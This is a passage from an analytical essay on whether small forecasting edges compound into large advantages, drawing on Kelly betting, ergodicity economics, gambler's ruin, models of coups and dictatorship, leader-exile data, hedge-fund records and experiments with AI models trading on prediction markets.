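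Kelly had anticipated part of the objection, writing that if the betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being rich compared with being broke. He used the logarithm because it makes repeated gains add up, not as a measure of how much people enjoy money. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* develops this defence, treating the logarithm as a measure of growth over time. Toda replies that maximising growth matches ordinary economic theory only for people who value wealth logarithmically.

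Some evidence suggests that people adjust to the kind of gamble they face. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants' choices were close to those predicted by logarithmic utility when gains multiplied, and by linear utility when gains added up. But Toda notes that other economists have criticised the experiment, and it cannot show what people ought to want.

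*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) accepts Samuelson's points as theory but argues that Kelly betting is still very useful in practice. Ziemba reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each paying back an average of 1.14 for every 1 staked. Full Kelly bettors started with 1,000 and typically finished with about 17,000, but 130 made no profit and one finished with 18. Half-Kelly bettors typically finished with about 8,000, and only 46 made no profit.

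*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) largely supports Paul Samuelson's position. It shows that over long periods, the best choice usually depends on very unlikely outcomes. For investors whose aversion to risk does not change with wealth, even a perfect forecast of how many good and bad years lie ahead adds nothing to the long-run growth rate, as those investors value it. But that forecast covers only how many bets will succeed, while a faction with a predictive edge, like Kelly's gambler, has some idea of which ones will.

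### What a faction stakes

According to Kelly, the theory applies outside gambling only if the bettor can reinvest profits and vary the amount staked.

In politics, money, allies, offices and reputation correspond to wealth in the Kelly model. Money fits best, since a party can count it and divide it into stakes of any size. Allies are harder to count and may all leave at once. Offices can't always be divided, since a faction can offer one ministry out of ten but not a tenth of the prime minister's job. Reputation is hardest to control, because a public defeat may damage it whether or not the faction meant to risk it.

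A gambler can lose only the amount bet, but a faction may lose more than it intended to stake, which can easily wipe out a small edge. With a 55% chance of winning, the edge disappears if the faction loses about 22% more in a defeat than it gains in a victory. If it loses 20% more, it still has an edge, but its best stake falls from 10% of its resources to less than 1%. Even when gains and losses are equal, the average gain is only a tenth of the stake, so a faction that spends that much on lawyers or organisers gains nothing on average.

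Some victories cannot be reinvested. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. With a 55% chance of winning, he gains ten cents a week on average, so he needs about 100 weeks to turn $10 into $20 and another 200 to reach $40. A faction that wins a lawsuit over fishing rights may be in the same position if the ruling brings it nothing it can use in the next dispute.

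### Who sets the odds

In a betting market, the bettors' own wagers set the odds. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that if everyone stakes the Kelly amount, the market price is the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth. Money then moves towards whoever forecasts best.

Suppose factions A and B start with equal resources, and each believes it has a 55% chance of winning every contest between them, but only A is right. If both stake the Kelly amount, A will hold nine-tenths of their combined resources once it has won eleven more contests than it has lost, which typically takes about 110 contests. This is a strong argument for the compounding view, since A has only a small edge and never takes a large risk.

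But B has to keep making the same mistake. When it is down to a tenth of the resources, it stakes about 17% of what it has left on each contest, up from 10% at the start. A more sensible B would give some weight to the market's forecast as well as its own. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking half the Kelly amount is equivalent to averaging the two forecasts and then staking the full amount. If B trusted the market completely, it would stop betting and A could no longer win anything.

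People in politics bargain over what they will risk and what they will get in return, rather than taking odds posted by a bookmaker, and the terms depend on what everyone expects. A faction that foresees an outsider winning the party leadership might be promised a ministry for its early support. Once everyone expects the outsider to win, the same support may earn the faction little.

Factions also cannot refuse every bad bet. A party has to vote on the budget and defend seats it will probably lose. Thorp studied a similar problem in blackjack, where players sometimes have to make small bets on poor hands while they wait for good ones. Suppose a faction has a 55% chance in half of its contests and a 45% chance in the other half, and it must stake a third as much on the bad ones as on the good ones. Its best stake on the good ones falls from 10% to about 6%, and its growth falls by about 60%.

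### Where the model fits

A faction with a 55% chance of winning each contest needs 138 contests, one after another, to double its resources. That takes two years and eight months at one contest a week, or eleven and a half years at one a month. With a 51% chance and weekly contests, it takes about 67 years.

Gamblers can bet far more often. In 1994, Thorp tested a sports betting system by placing five to fifteen bets a day on 101 days, with an average advantage of about 6%. The test started with $50,000 and made a profit of $123,000, somewhat more than the system predicted. Few political factions could find that many separate contests in so short a time, and even fewer could be sure that winning would bring the benefit they expected.

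| Activity | Can the stake be small? | How often? | Can winnings be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patronage | Yes | Every week | Usually |
| Legislation | Usually | Dozens of times a year | Partly |
| Campaigning | Yes | Many seats at once, every few years | After the election |
| Seizing power | No | Perhaps once | Only after success |

Routine patronage fits the model best. A party leader who is good at judging local officials' loyalty can give minor posts to those likely to be loyal, lose little on any who turn out badly, and rely on the others when filling the next set of posts.

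Legislation fits the Kelly model fairly well, because a party can trade support on one bill for support on another. But Kelly's gambler decides how much to bet, while a governing party's opponents can sometimes raise the stakes. If they turn a dispute over one clause into a vote of confidence, the government has to risk losing office over a question on which it meant to risk very little.

Campaigning resembles Kelly betting in that a party can divide its money among hundreds of seats. An edge in predicting which seats are close could win it several more of them. But the party makes all these bets at about the same time and can't use the winnings until the next election. The edge may still decide who governs, even though it can't compound during the campaign.

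The model fails for an attempt to seize power by force because plotters cannot choose to risk only part of their lives and liberty, such as 10%. At even odds, the larger the stake, the higher their chance of success must be before they can expect any growth.

| Share staked | Chance of winning needed for any growth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 87% |
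| 100% | 100% |

A larger prize does not change the last row. If a winning bet pays *b* times the stake, the Kelly stake is *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*. With a 55% chance of winning, this never rises above 55% of the gambler's wealth, however large the prize. A Kelly bettor would never risk everything on a coup, because one loss would leave nothing to bet with.

People do attempt coups, so they must be aiming at something other than long-run growth. Some may have a goal and a deadline. Thorp gives the example of a gambler who has one dollar and needs $1,024 after ten even-money bets. The gambler can get there only by staking everything every time, which works about 0.1% of the time if each bet has a 50% chance of winning and 0.25% if each has a 55% chance. Others may expect to lose everything anyway, like an officer who faces arrest next week and has no future gains to protect.

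## Irreversible defeat and the number of steps in a power struggle

A faction can use its edge again after an ordinary defeat, but not after ruin. The average result across many factions can therefore look excellent even when nearly all of them are ruined.

### Averages over many actors and over time

A process is ergodic if the average over many actors at one moment equals the average for one actor over a long time. If the averages differ, it is non-ergodic. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes non-ergodic processes as the usual case in the real world.

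The physicist Ole Peters illustrates the difference with a coin toss, an example that *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats. Heads raises a player's wealth by 50%, and tails cuts it by 40%. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost everyone who keeps playing gets poorer. If players start with 100, the typical player has about 0.5 after 100 tosses, while the average is about 13,000 because a few players win enormous sums.

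Ruin is a harsher case because a ruined player cannot toss again. Suppose 1,000 factions start with 100 units of resources each. In each crisis, 90% of the remaining factions gain 20% and the other 10% lose everything. Average resources, counting ruined factions as zero, grow by 8% per crisis. After 50 crises the average is about 4,700 units, but only about five factions still exist.

Better forecasts might help a faction survive a little more often. The next table shows how much difference this makes if the crises are independent and equally dangerous.

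| Chance of surviving each crisis | Chance of lasting 10 crises | Chance of lasting 20 | Average number survived before ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 9 |
| 92% | 43% | 19% | 11.5 |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 19 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 99 |

This arithmetic can support both the compounding view and the washing-out view. A faction with a 92% chance of surviving each crisis is 1.25 times as likely to survive ten crises as one with a 90% chance, and 2.4 times as likely to survive 40. Its relative advantage keeps growing with the number of crises. But its chance of surviving 40 is under 4%, so most likely neither faction will survive that long.

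Avoiding crises can help a faction as much as handling them better. A faction with a 90% chance of surviving each crisis has a 43% chance of surviving eight, the same as a faction with a 92% chance has of surviving ten. So a forecaster who could identify two avoidable crises out of ten would help as much as one who raised the chance of surviving each of the ten from 90% to 92%.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

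Peters draws on the coin toss to criticize expected utility theory, economists' usual description of choice under risk, in which a person weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) argues that this theory wrongly assumes ergodicity, and that correcting the mistake would resolve many puzzles in economics. In his approach, called ergodicity economics, people try to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) explains that an average over infinitely many gamblers is irrelevant to an individual gambler, who has no access to the others' winnings.

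Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no such assumption. It applies to a choice that one person makes once, and it doesn't require anyone to receive the average. It can also explain why someone would refuse even a single round of the coin toss. For a person who values every doubling of wealth equally, a 40% loss hurts more than a 50% gain helps.

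They also give an example in which the growth rule leads to an absurd choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. In each round of the second, their wealth has a 99.99% chance of growing tenfold and a 0.01% chance of being divided by 10^200,000. Almost anyone would choose the second process, which gives a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But the first has the higher average growth rate, because on a logarithmic scale the tiny chance of near-total loss outweighs the likely gain.

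By the same reasoning, a Kelly bettor would never attempt a coup. A leader who followed the growth rule strictly could not even take office in a country where coups happen. Doctor and colleagues add that growth rates do not exist for outcomes that have no numerical value. A faction can therefore calculate a growth rate for its campaign fund but not for its leader's liberty.

Doctor and colleagues also question the experiment in which people seemed to adjust to whether gains added up or multiplied. In the early version they examined, participants made 312 choices under each condition, but only ten of these, drawn at random, counted towards a payment at the end. The experimenters analysed each choice as though it paid out immediately. Multiplied gains are also harder to estimate than added ones, so participants may have been more cautious with them simply because they were less sure what they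 would get.

Some of the disagreement is about how much is new. In a passage that Toda quotes, Peters acknowledged that gamblers already knew the growth rule as Kelly's criterion, and he called framing it as a question of ergodicity a "modest contribution".

The figures in the survival table don't depend on either theory. A faction with a 90% chance of surviving each of ten independent crises has a 35% chance of surviving all ten, whatever it is trying to maximise. The choice of theory can affect whether a leader should accept that chance.

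### How many steps it takes to win

A struggle works differently from a run of deadly crises when both sides can absorb some losses. The simplest mathematical model of such a struggle is gambler's ruin. Suppose factions A and B each start with ten units of resources. At every step, the loser gives one unit to the winner, and the struggle ends when one side has nothing left.

If each side can lose *N* units and A wins each step with probability *p*, A's odds of winning the whole struggle are its odds of winning one step raised to the power *N*, or (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*N*. A 51% chance of winning a step gives odds of about 1.04 to 1. With ten units each, A's odds of winning the struggle are 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance.

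| Units each side can lose | A's chance with 51% per step | Average number of steps | A's chance with 55% per step | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1 | 55% | 1 |
| 10 | 60% | 99 | 88% | 76 |
| 50 | 88% | 1,904 | over 99.9% | 500 |

A 51% edge can therefore decide only a very long struggle. At one step a week, 1,904 steps take more than 36 years, and A would have to keep its edge throughout. With a 55% edge, A reaches the same 88% chance in about 76 steps, or a year and a half.

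An edge can even make up for a large difference in resources. If A starts with ten units and B with 50, A has a 17% chance of winning when the two factions are equally skilled. That rises to 36% if A has a 51% chance of winning each step, and to 87% if A has a 55% chance. The 87% figure is one of the strongest results for the compounding view, but the struggle then takes about 420 steps on average, and B has to let it continue in small steps while its lead disappears.

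### Bold and timid play

B would do better to raise the stakes. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out why in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. As Shepp (2009) describes their problem, a gambler owes money to the mafia, will die unless he repays it, and can raise the money only through a casino's unfavourable bets. His best plan is bold play, which means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

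Suppose the gambler has a quarter of the money needed to repay the debt and a 49% chance of winning each even-money bet. Bold play requires two wins in a row, which happens 24% of the time. If the gambler bets one hundredth of the debt each time, the chance of reaching the target is only 3%. Luck can easily overcome a slight disadvantage in two bets, but rarely over the hundreds or thousands of bets that small stakes require.

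A gambler with favourable bets should instead play timidly, staking the minimum each time, because this gives the best chance of reaching the target (*Red and Black*, 1997). *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Dubins, 1998) showed that this holds even when the chance of winning changes with the gambler's wealth, as long as that chance never falls below one half. A faction whose edge shrank as its power grew could therefore still do best with small steps, provided that it never became the weaker forecaster.

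Timid play is even more cautious than staking the Kelly amount, because it is meant to reach the target eventually rather than to build wealth quickly. A faction that needs to win before the next election may have to take larger risks.

Dubins and Savage's gambler plays against a casino, which has no strategy of its own. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* studies two rivals who each choose their stakes. It finds an equilibrium in which the disadvantaged player plays boldly and the favoured one plays timidly, and neither would gain by changing strategy alone.

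In the gambler's ruin model, B could do much better by risking everything at once. When each side starts with ten units and A has a 55% chance of winning each step, B wins the struggle only 12% of the time if one unit is at stake per step. If B can force a single showdown for everything, its chance is 45%. If it waits until it has only five of the 20 units, it needs two all-or-nothing wins in a row, so its chance drops to 20%, though that is still far better than the 3% it would have with one-unit steps.

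A rival, B, that recognises A's edge early can cancel most of its effect by forcing a decisive contest before A has accumulated many small gains. B could bring down the government or attempt a coup, for example. A's best response is to keep disputes small. It might concede a minor point so that B has no reason to risk everything over it.

The calculation assumes that A has the same 55% chance in a showdown as in a routine dispute. If A already controls the army, it may have a 90% chance, and B would be foolish to attack. But a showdown may depend on something that A's forecasts barely cover, such as what each garrison expects the others to do, in which case A may lose even its 5-point edge.

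Institutions can also limit how much either side can stake. A court that strikes down emergency decrees, or a constitution that fixes the date of the next election, makes it harder to risk everything on one dispute. Such limits tend to make the struggle longer, which helps the better forecaster. They also make the weaker side's best strategy less obvious. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that under some limits on the size of a bet, including some between a quarter and a third of the target, staking as much as possible is not always best.

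### Dictators who take power a little at a time

Some rulers have good reason to keep each step small. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who depends on a coalition of powerful allies. The dictator can use the office to take power from them, and their main defence is to threaten a coup, which is dangerous for them too. The allies also see only part of what the dictator does, so they may not know whether a new appointment is routine or an attempt to take control of the security service.

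The model leads to two kinds of dictatorship. In a contested dictatorship, the allies can still remove the ruler, and this threat limits how much the ruler can take. If the ruler takes enough steps without being removed, the allies become too weak for the threat to be credible. The dictatorship is then established, and the ruler has a decisive advantage over the allies.

Danger that declines with each step has a very different effect from danger that stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictator's first step has a 10% chance of provoking a successful coup by the dictator's allies, the second 9%, and so on down to 1% for the tenth, after which the allies can do nothing. The dictator then has a 57% chance of getting through all ten steps and keeping power permanently. If better forecasts cut every risk by a fifth, that chance rises to 64%, which is a modest gain but a lasting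 one for any dictator who survives because of it.

Better political forecasting could favour the allies rather than the dictator who is trying to take control. In Svolik's model, the dictator's opportunity comes from the allies' uncertainty, so a system that helped them recognise a power grab early would let them act while they still could.

The timing of each step matters as well as its size. Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when a coup is temporarily difficult than when the danger is greatest. One such time is just after a successful coup brings a new dictator to power. A ruler can recognize that opportunity without any forecasting advantage, though better forecasts might reveal less obvious ones.

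Power can also build up quickly. *The Rush to Personalize* (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, 2023) found that dictators make large and fairly rapid gains in personal power after failed coups. This makes forcing an early showdown riskier for a challenger, because a loss may give the ruler in a few months what would otherwise have taken years of small steps.

Rulers do not always become safer as they grow stronger. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors in which members of a ruling group can eliminate one another. Any subgroup with more power than the rest can expel them and divide the spoils, but its members must then worry that some of them will expel the others.

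In their example, four people have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest can defeat any two of the others but not all three, who have a combined power of 12. The three therefore remove the strongest. They can trust one another afterwards because none is stronger than the other two combined and no two would remove the third. If two did, the stronger would then remove the weaker. Acemoglu and co-authors suggest that something similar happened to Lavrentii Beria, whom other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death.

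If the strongest member had a power of 13 instead of 10, it could defeat the other three together and take everything. A few small gains could thus turn the most likely victim into the sole ruler. But a leader who gains power in small steps has to pass through the range in which the others have both a reason to unite against it and the strength to defeat it. Getting through safely depends on judging whether they will unite, so a predictive edge might be very valuable there.

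### What happens to leaders who lose power

How often defeat is final depends heavily on how a leader loses office. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) presents a dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, including the worst punishment each one suffered within a year of leaving office. An irregular exit breaks the country's rules and conventions, usually through force or the threat of it.

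| How the leader lost office | Number of leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly, such as by losing an election | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregularly, such as in a coup | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removed by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Most politicians who lose an election can try again, but a leader who loses power in a coup has about a two in five chance of prison or death within a year. Democratic politics, with its many small contests, is therefore much closer than a struggle by force to the conditions that help small predictive edges compound.

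The figures cover people who had governed a country, not plotters who never took power, so they do not measure the chance of ruin for someone deciding whether to attempt a coup.

Leaders who expect punishment may also take large gambles. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, argues that leaders care about how they will lose office as well as whether they will lose it. In earlier research, Goemans found that fear of what would follow defeat explained why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. To such a leader, a settlement that preserves the country but ends in prison may look little better than total defeat. A rival that corners this leader through many small victories may provoke the kind of gamble in which its predictive edge helps it least.

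Even a very high risk of ruin does not keep people out of politics. Eight Haitian presidents in a row lost power between December 1908 and July 1915. Four went into exile, one went to prison and three died violently. Goemans and colleagues suggest that people may still have wanted the presidency because contenders outside government also risked persecution. If staying out is also dangerous, a faction cannot protect itself by waiting for a better opportunity.

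### When exile is not the end

Exile, the most common punishment after an irregular exit, is often temporary. Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, followed 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014, 53 of whom later returned home. Among those who returned, 58% held public office again and 19% became head of state again. João Bernardo "Nino" Vieira of Guinea-Bissau went into exile in 1999 after losing a civil war, came home in 2005 and won the presidential election that year.

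*Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025), the published version of the research, concludes that most exiled leaders return and resume power. The 2022 figures support a weaker claim. Most of those who returned regained public office, but they made up only about a third of all 91 exiles, and about one exile in nine became head of state again.

Even so, this changes the survival calculation. If prison and death are always final, and a third of exiles eventually regain office, then about two-thirds of the irregular exits in Archigos count as final defeats, instead of the four-fifths that led to some kind of punishment. A faction with a 10% chance of defeat in each crisis would then face about a 6.6% chance of final defeat. Its chance of avoiding final defeat through ten crises would rise from 35% to about 50%, a larger improvement than the two-point edge provided, which raised it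 to 43%. The estimate is rough, because the two datasets cover different periods and former leaders are better known than most exiles.

Returning to politics also doesn't mean regaining the same position. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition?* points out that exile deprives opponents of resources and can damage their standing at home. Some leaders overcome this quickly. Makarios III of Cyprus returned as president five months after the 1974 coup that removed him. But the returning leaders that Kubota and colleagues studied had been away for an average of 2,416 days (over six and a half years), and over 70% came back with their home country's permission.

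## What trading on small edges has shown

Financial markets are the best place to test whether small predictive edges add up to a large advantage. Traders make thousands of bets, soon learn the results and can usually carry on after a loss. If small edges did not add up under those conditions, they would be unlikely to do so in politics.

### Skill and the number of bets

In 1989, the investment researcher Richard Grinold published what he called the fundamental law of active management. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* gives it as

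information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets).

The information ratio is a fund's average return above a benchmark, such as a share index, divided by how much that extra return typically varies. Skill is the correlation between the fund's forecasts and the actual returns, which is 0 for guesses and 1 for perfect forecasts. If every bet is on whether a price will rise or fall by a fixed amount, a fund with a skill of 0.05 is right 52.5% of the time.

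A fund's information ratio is its skill multiplied by the square root of the number of independent bets it makes a year. The square root appears for the same reason as in the earlier example of the two factions. A fund with a skill of 0.05 has a ratio of 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 if it makes 400 bets a year, and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 if it makes 4. If returns follow a bell curve, the fund beats its benchmark in about 84% of years with 400 bets and in 54% with 4.

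Counting independent bets is harder than counting trades. Kraut, Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha*, show that when a fund's returns depend on a few shared factors, its information ratio has a ceiling no matter how many stocks it holds. A fund that buys 400 different stocks because it expects interest rates to fall has made little more than one bet. Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Equity Optimization Issues IV*, accept the mathematics of the fundamental law of active management but argue that it ignores uncertainty about the forecasts and practical limits on what a fund can do.

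### The Medallion fund

The most famous success is Medallion, a hedge fund that the mathematician James Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, runs for its own employees. The fund earned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after fees from 1988 to 2018, according to calculations by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, reported by CXO Advisory. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund never had a losing year before fees.

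The unbroken run of 31 profitable years is less remarkable than the average return of 66%, which luck would hardly explain. A fund with no special skill and a three in four chance of making money each year would have about one chance in 7,500 of making money 31 years in a row. There were roughly 3,000 hedge funds in 1998, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). If all of them had lasted 31 years, there would have been about a one in three chance of at least one such run by luck.

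The returns are hard to check. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* made them public, and AIER points out that only regulators and auditors have had access to the firm's accounts. A reporter's calculation in Financial Advisor's *Is Trump Backer Robert Mercer a Billionaire?* also came to about 40% a year after fees, but it relied partly on figures from investors.

The often-repeated claim that Medallion is right on only 50.75% of its trades comes from a remark by Robert Mercer, who helped run Renaissance. Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman* (2021) quotes it from Zuckerman's book. The remark leaves out how large the winning and losing trades were.

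If the number is right, and wins and losses are about equal in size, it corresponds to a skill of 0.015. Medallion's average return before fees was about 2.1 times its typical yearly variation. By Grinold's law, a fund with a skill of 0.015 would need about 19,000 independent bets a year to reach that ratio, or about 75 per trading day. A faction with the same hit rate that made 401 decisions would get more right than wrong only 62% of the time.

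Cornell also calculated that $100 invested in Medallion in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by 2018 before fees. In practice, nobody could have left all the money in, because the fund appears to pay out large sums every year to stay the same size, according to 7 Circles' *Renaissance*. Bigger trades push prices further against the trader, so a larger fund would earn less on each dollar.

This limit greatly reduces long-run gains. Suppose a $10 billion fund earns 40% a year. If it could reinvest everything at the same rate, it would have $289 billion after ten years. If it pays out its profits each year instead, it is still a $10 billion fund after ten years, and its owners have received $40 billion. Their gains grow by the same amount each year, like those of Kelly's gambler who could bet only one dollar a week.

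Renaissance's funds for outside investors have done less well than Medallion, and Simons agreed that they had, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). In 2016, a slow year for Medallion, it gained 25% even after its higher fees, while two of the outside funds gained 21.5% and 10.7%. In Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*, Cornell calls the outside funds' returns "relatively mundane".

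Renaissance's largest fund for outside investors gained 22.7% in 2024 but lost 14.39% in October 2025, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Suffers Huge Losses in October*. Its assets had fallen from nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020 to just under $20 billion. The fund gained 12.65% in November, leaving it up 2.34% for the year (Taub 2025, *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*).

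The same firm gets much more ordinary results when it manages more money and holds its positions for longer. One possible explanation is Grinold's law. If two funds are equally skilled, but one replaces its bets every two days and the other every hundred days, the first makes fifty times as many bets and has about seven times the information ratio. Another possible explanation, from Barak and Edelman, is that skill itself counts for less over longer horizons. We cannot separate the two effects using the returns alone.

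### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. It looked for small differences between the prices of similar assets and bet that the differences would shrink. Each difference was worth very little, so the fund borrowed heavily to make larger bets.

The hedge fund LTCM had about $4.8 billion of capital at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*. By the end of August it held more than $125 billion of assets. If a fund has $26 of assets for every dollar of capital, a fall of less than 4% in those assets is enough to wipe it out. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that most of the hedge funds that filed reports with the US futures regulator had less than $2 of assets per dollar of capital.

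Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, and frightened investors everywhere moved into the safest assets. The price differences widened when LTCM needed them to shrink. According to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, the fund lost more than 90% of its capital that year, and the US central bank arranged a private rescue because it feared the effect of a sudden sale on other markets. Fourteen banks took part in the rescue, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record.

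LTCM may well have had an edge, but a fund with large debts may have to sell before its bets pay off, because lenders can demand more collateral when prices move against it. A fund that loses 90% of its capital has to grow what is left tenfold to recover, which takes about seven years even at 40% a year.

Nick Patterson, who worked at Renaissance, thought LTCM's basic mistake was believing its models were true. In a passage that Novel Investor quotes, he says Renaissance assumed its models captured only some aspects of reality. Such caution has limits, since several quantitative funds lost heavily in August 2007 when they held similar positions.

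### Edges that other people learn about

Even a trader who bets sensible amounts may see an edge shrink. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 characteristics of companies that researchers had found to predict share returns. They compared the profits from trading on each characteristic during the years covered by the original study, between the end of that study's data and its publication, and after publication.

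Profits were 26% lower in the second period and 58% lower in the third. The 26% drop is a rough upper limit on how much of the original profit was luck, since few traders could have read the research yet. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictor and traded on it.

Much of the profit survived publication, so edges do not always vanish when rivals learn of them. But a fund whose skill falls by 58%, from 0.05 to 0.021, needs nearly six times as many bets to keep the same information ratio. A political faction whose rivals copied its methods would have trouble finding six times as many decisions to make.

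### AI systems that trade

Researchers have recently given AI systems real money to bet on prediction markets. These markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on the American exchange Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its recent results, and could search the web, write notes and trade. It could put no more than 15% of its account into any one market.

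From 9 February, the same models also traded with real money on a second exchange, Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi bets won | Kalshi return | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
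| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | no trades |

Every model lost money on Kalshi. Losses on Polymarket were smaller, perhaps partly because the models traded less there, with none making more than 155 trades. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's results depended most on the accuracy of its first bet on each market, and that doing more research made no clear difference. Both conclusions are uncertain because the study covered only six models, and the model that lost least on Kalshi won fewer than a third of its settled bets there.

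Whether a win rate is profitable depends on the prices paid. Someone who buys contracts at 20 cents makes money by winning more than 20% of the time, while someone who buys at 80 cents needs to win more than 80%. On Polymarket, the Grok 4.20 test version won 71.4% of its settled bets but lost money.

The same model came closest to success on Kalshi. After 17 days of correct forecasts about the weather and financial markets, its account reached $11,555 on 6 February. Five days later, the account lost 9% in under six hours because several related bets failed together. Most of the models' settled bets were on the weather, where one mistaken forecast of a cold front can lose several bets at once.

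This experiment is weak evidence against today's AI systems, because newer models have replaced all six models it tested. It also lasted only 57 days and covered a narrow range of subjects. But Zhang and colleagues avoided the selection bias in famous trading records by reporting every account, including the worst.

### How accurate forecasters lose money

Trading costs alone can exceed a small edge. Kalshi charges 1.75 cents to accept an existing offer on a 50-cent contract, according to *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026). Suppose a forecaster gives a 51% chance to many events that the market prices at 50%, and 51% of them happen. The forecaster is calibrated and more accurate than the market, but pays 51.75 cents for contracts worth 51 cents on average. A trader with Mercer's hit rate of 50.75% would lose a cent per contract. Posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept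 it costs 0.44 cents, which would leave that trader a profit of about 0.3 cents per contract.

Accurate forecasters can also lose money by staking badly, even without fees. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be pictured as a three-candidate election.

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y | Candidate Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
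| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Both the forecaster and the market are badly wrong, but the forecaster's squared error is slightly smaller. The Kelly rule for several outcomes divides the bettor's money in proportion to the forecasts, so 96% of it goes on X and Y. On average, the bettor gets back 72 cents for each dollar. The Kelly rule assumes that the forecast is true, so a bettor whose forecast is merely closer to the truth than the market's can still lose money.

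Gu and colleagues propose a rule that does turn a lead in accuracy into an expected profit. For a yes-or-no question, let the market price be *q*, the forecast *p* and the true chance *t*. A bettor who buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts makes an average profit, before costs, of

2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = Brier edge over the market + (*p* − *q*)².

The last term is never negative, so anyone with a positive Brier edge makes money on average if costs are low enough. If the market price is 50%, the forecast 60% and the true chance 56%, the edge is 0.002, the last term is 0.01, and the average profit is 1.2 cents. (When *p* is below *q*, the bettor bets against the event.)

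The same formula shows that a trader can profit without forecasting more accurately than the market. Suppose the market price is 50%, the forecast is 90% and the true chance is 60%. The forecast is much less accurate than the price, but the bettor still makes 8 cents on average because the event is more likely than the price implies. A faction could likewise win with confident forecasts that were poor except in judging whether events were more or less likely than others believed.

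Gu and colleagues tested the new rule on 94,453 past forecasts by 18 AI models, using simulated bets that did not move prices. Claude Fable 5 was more accurate than the market, and betting on its forecasts with the new rule would have returned 29%. Betting with the Kelly rule would have lost the whole stake. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market on average, but betting on its forecasts with the new rule would still have returned 17%.

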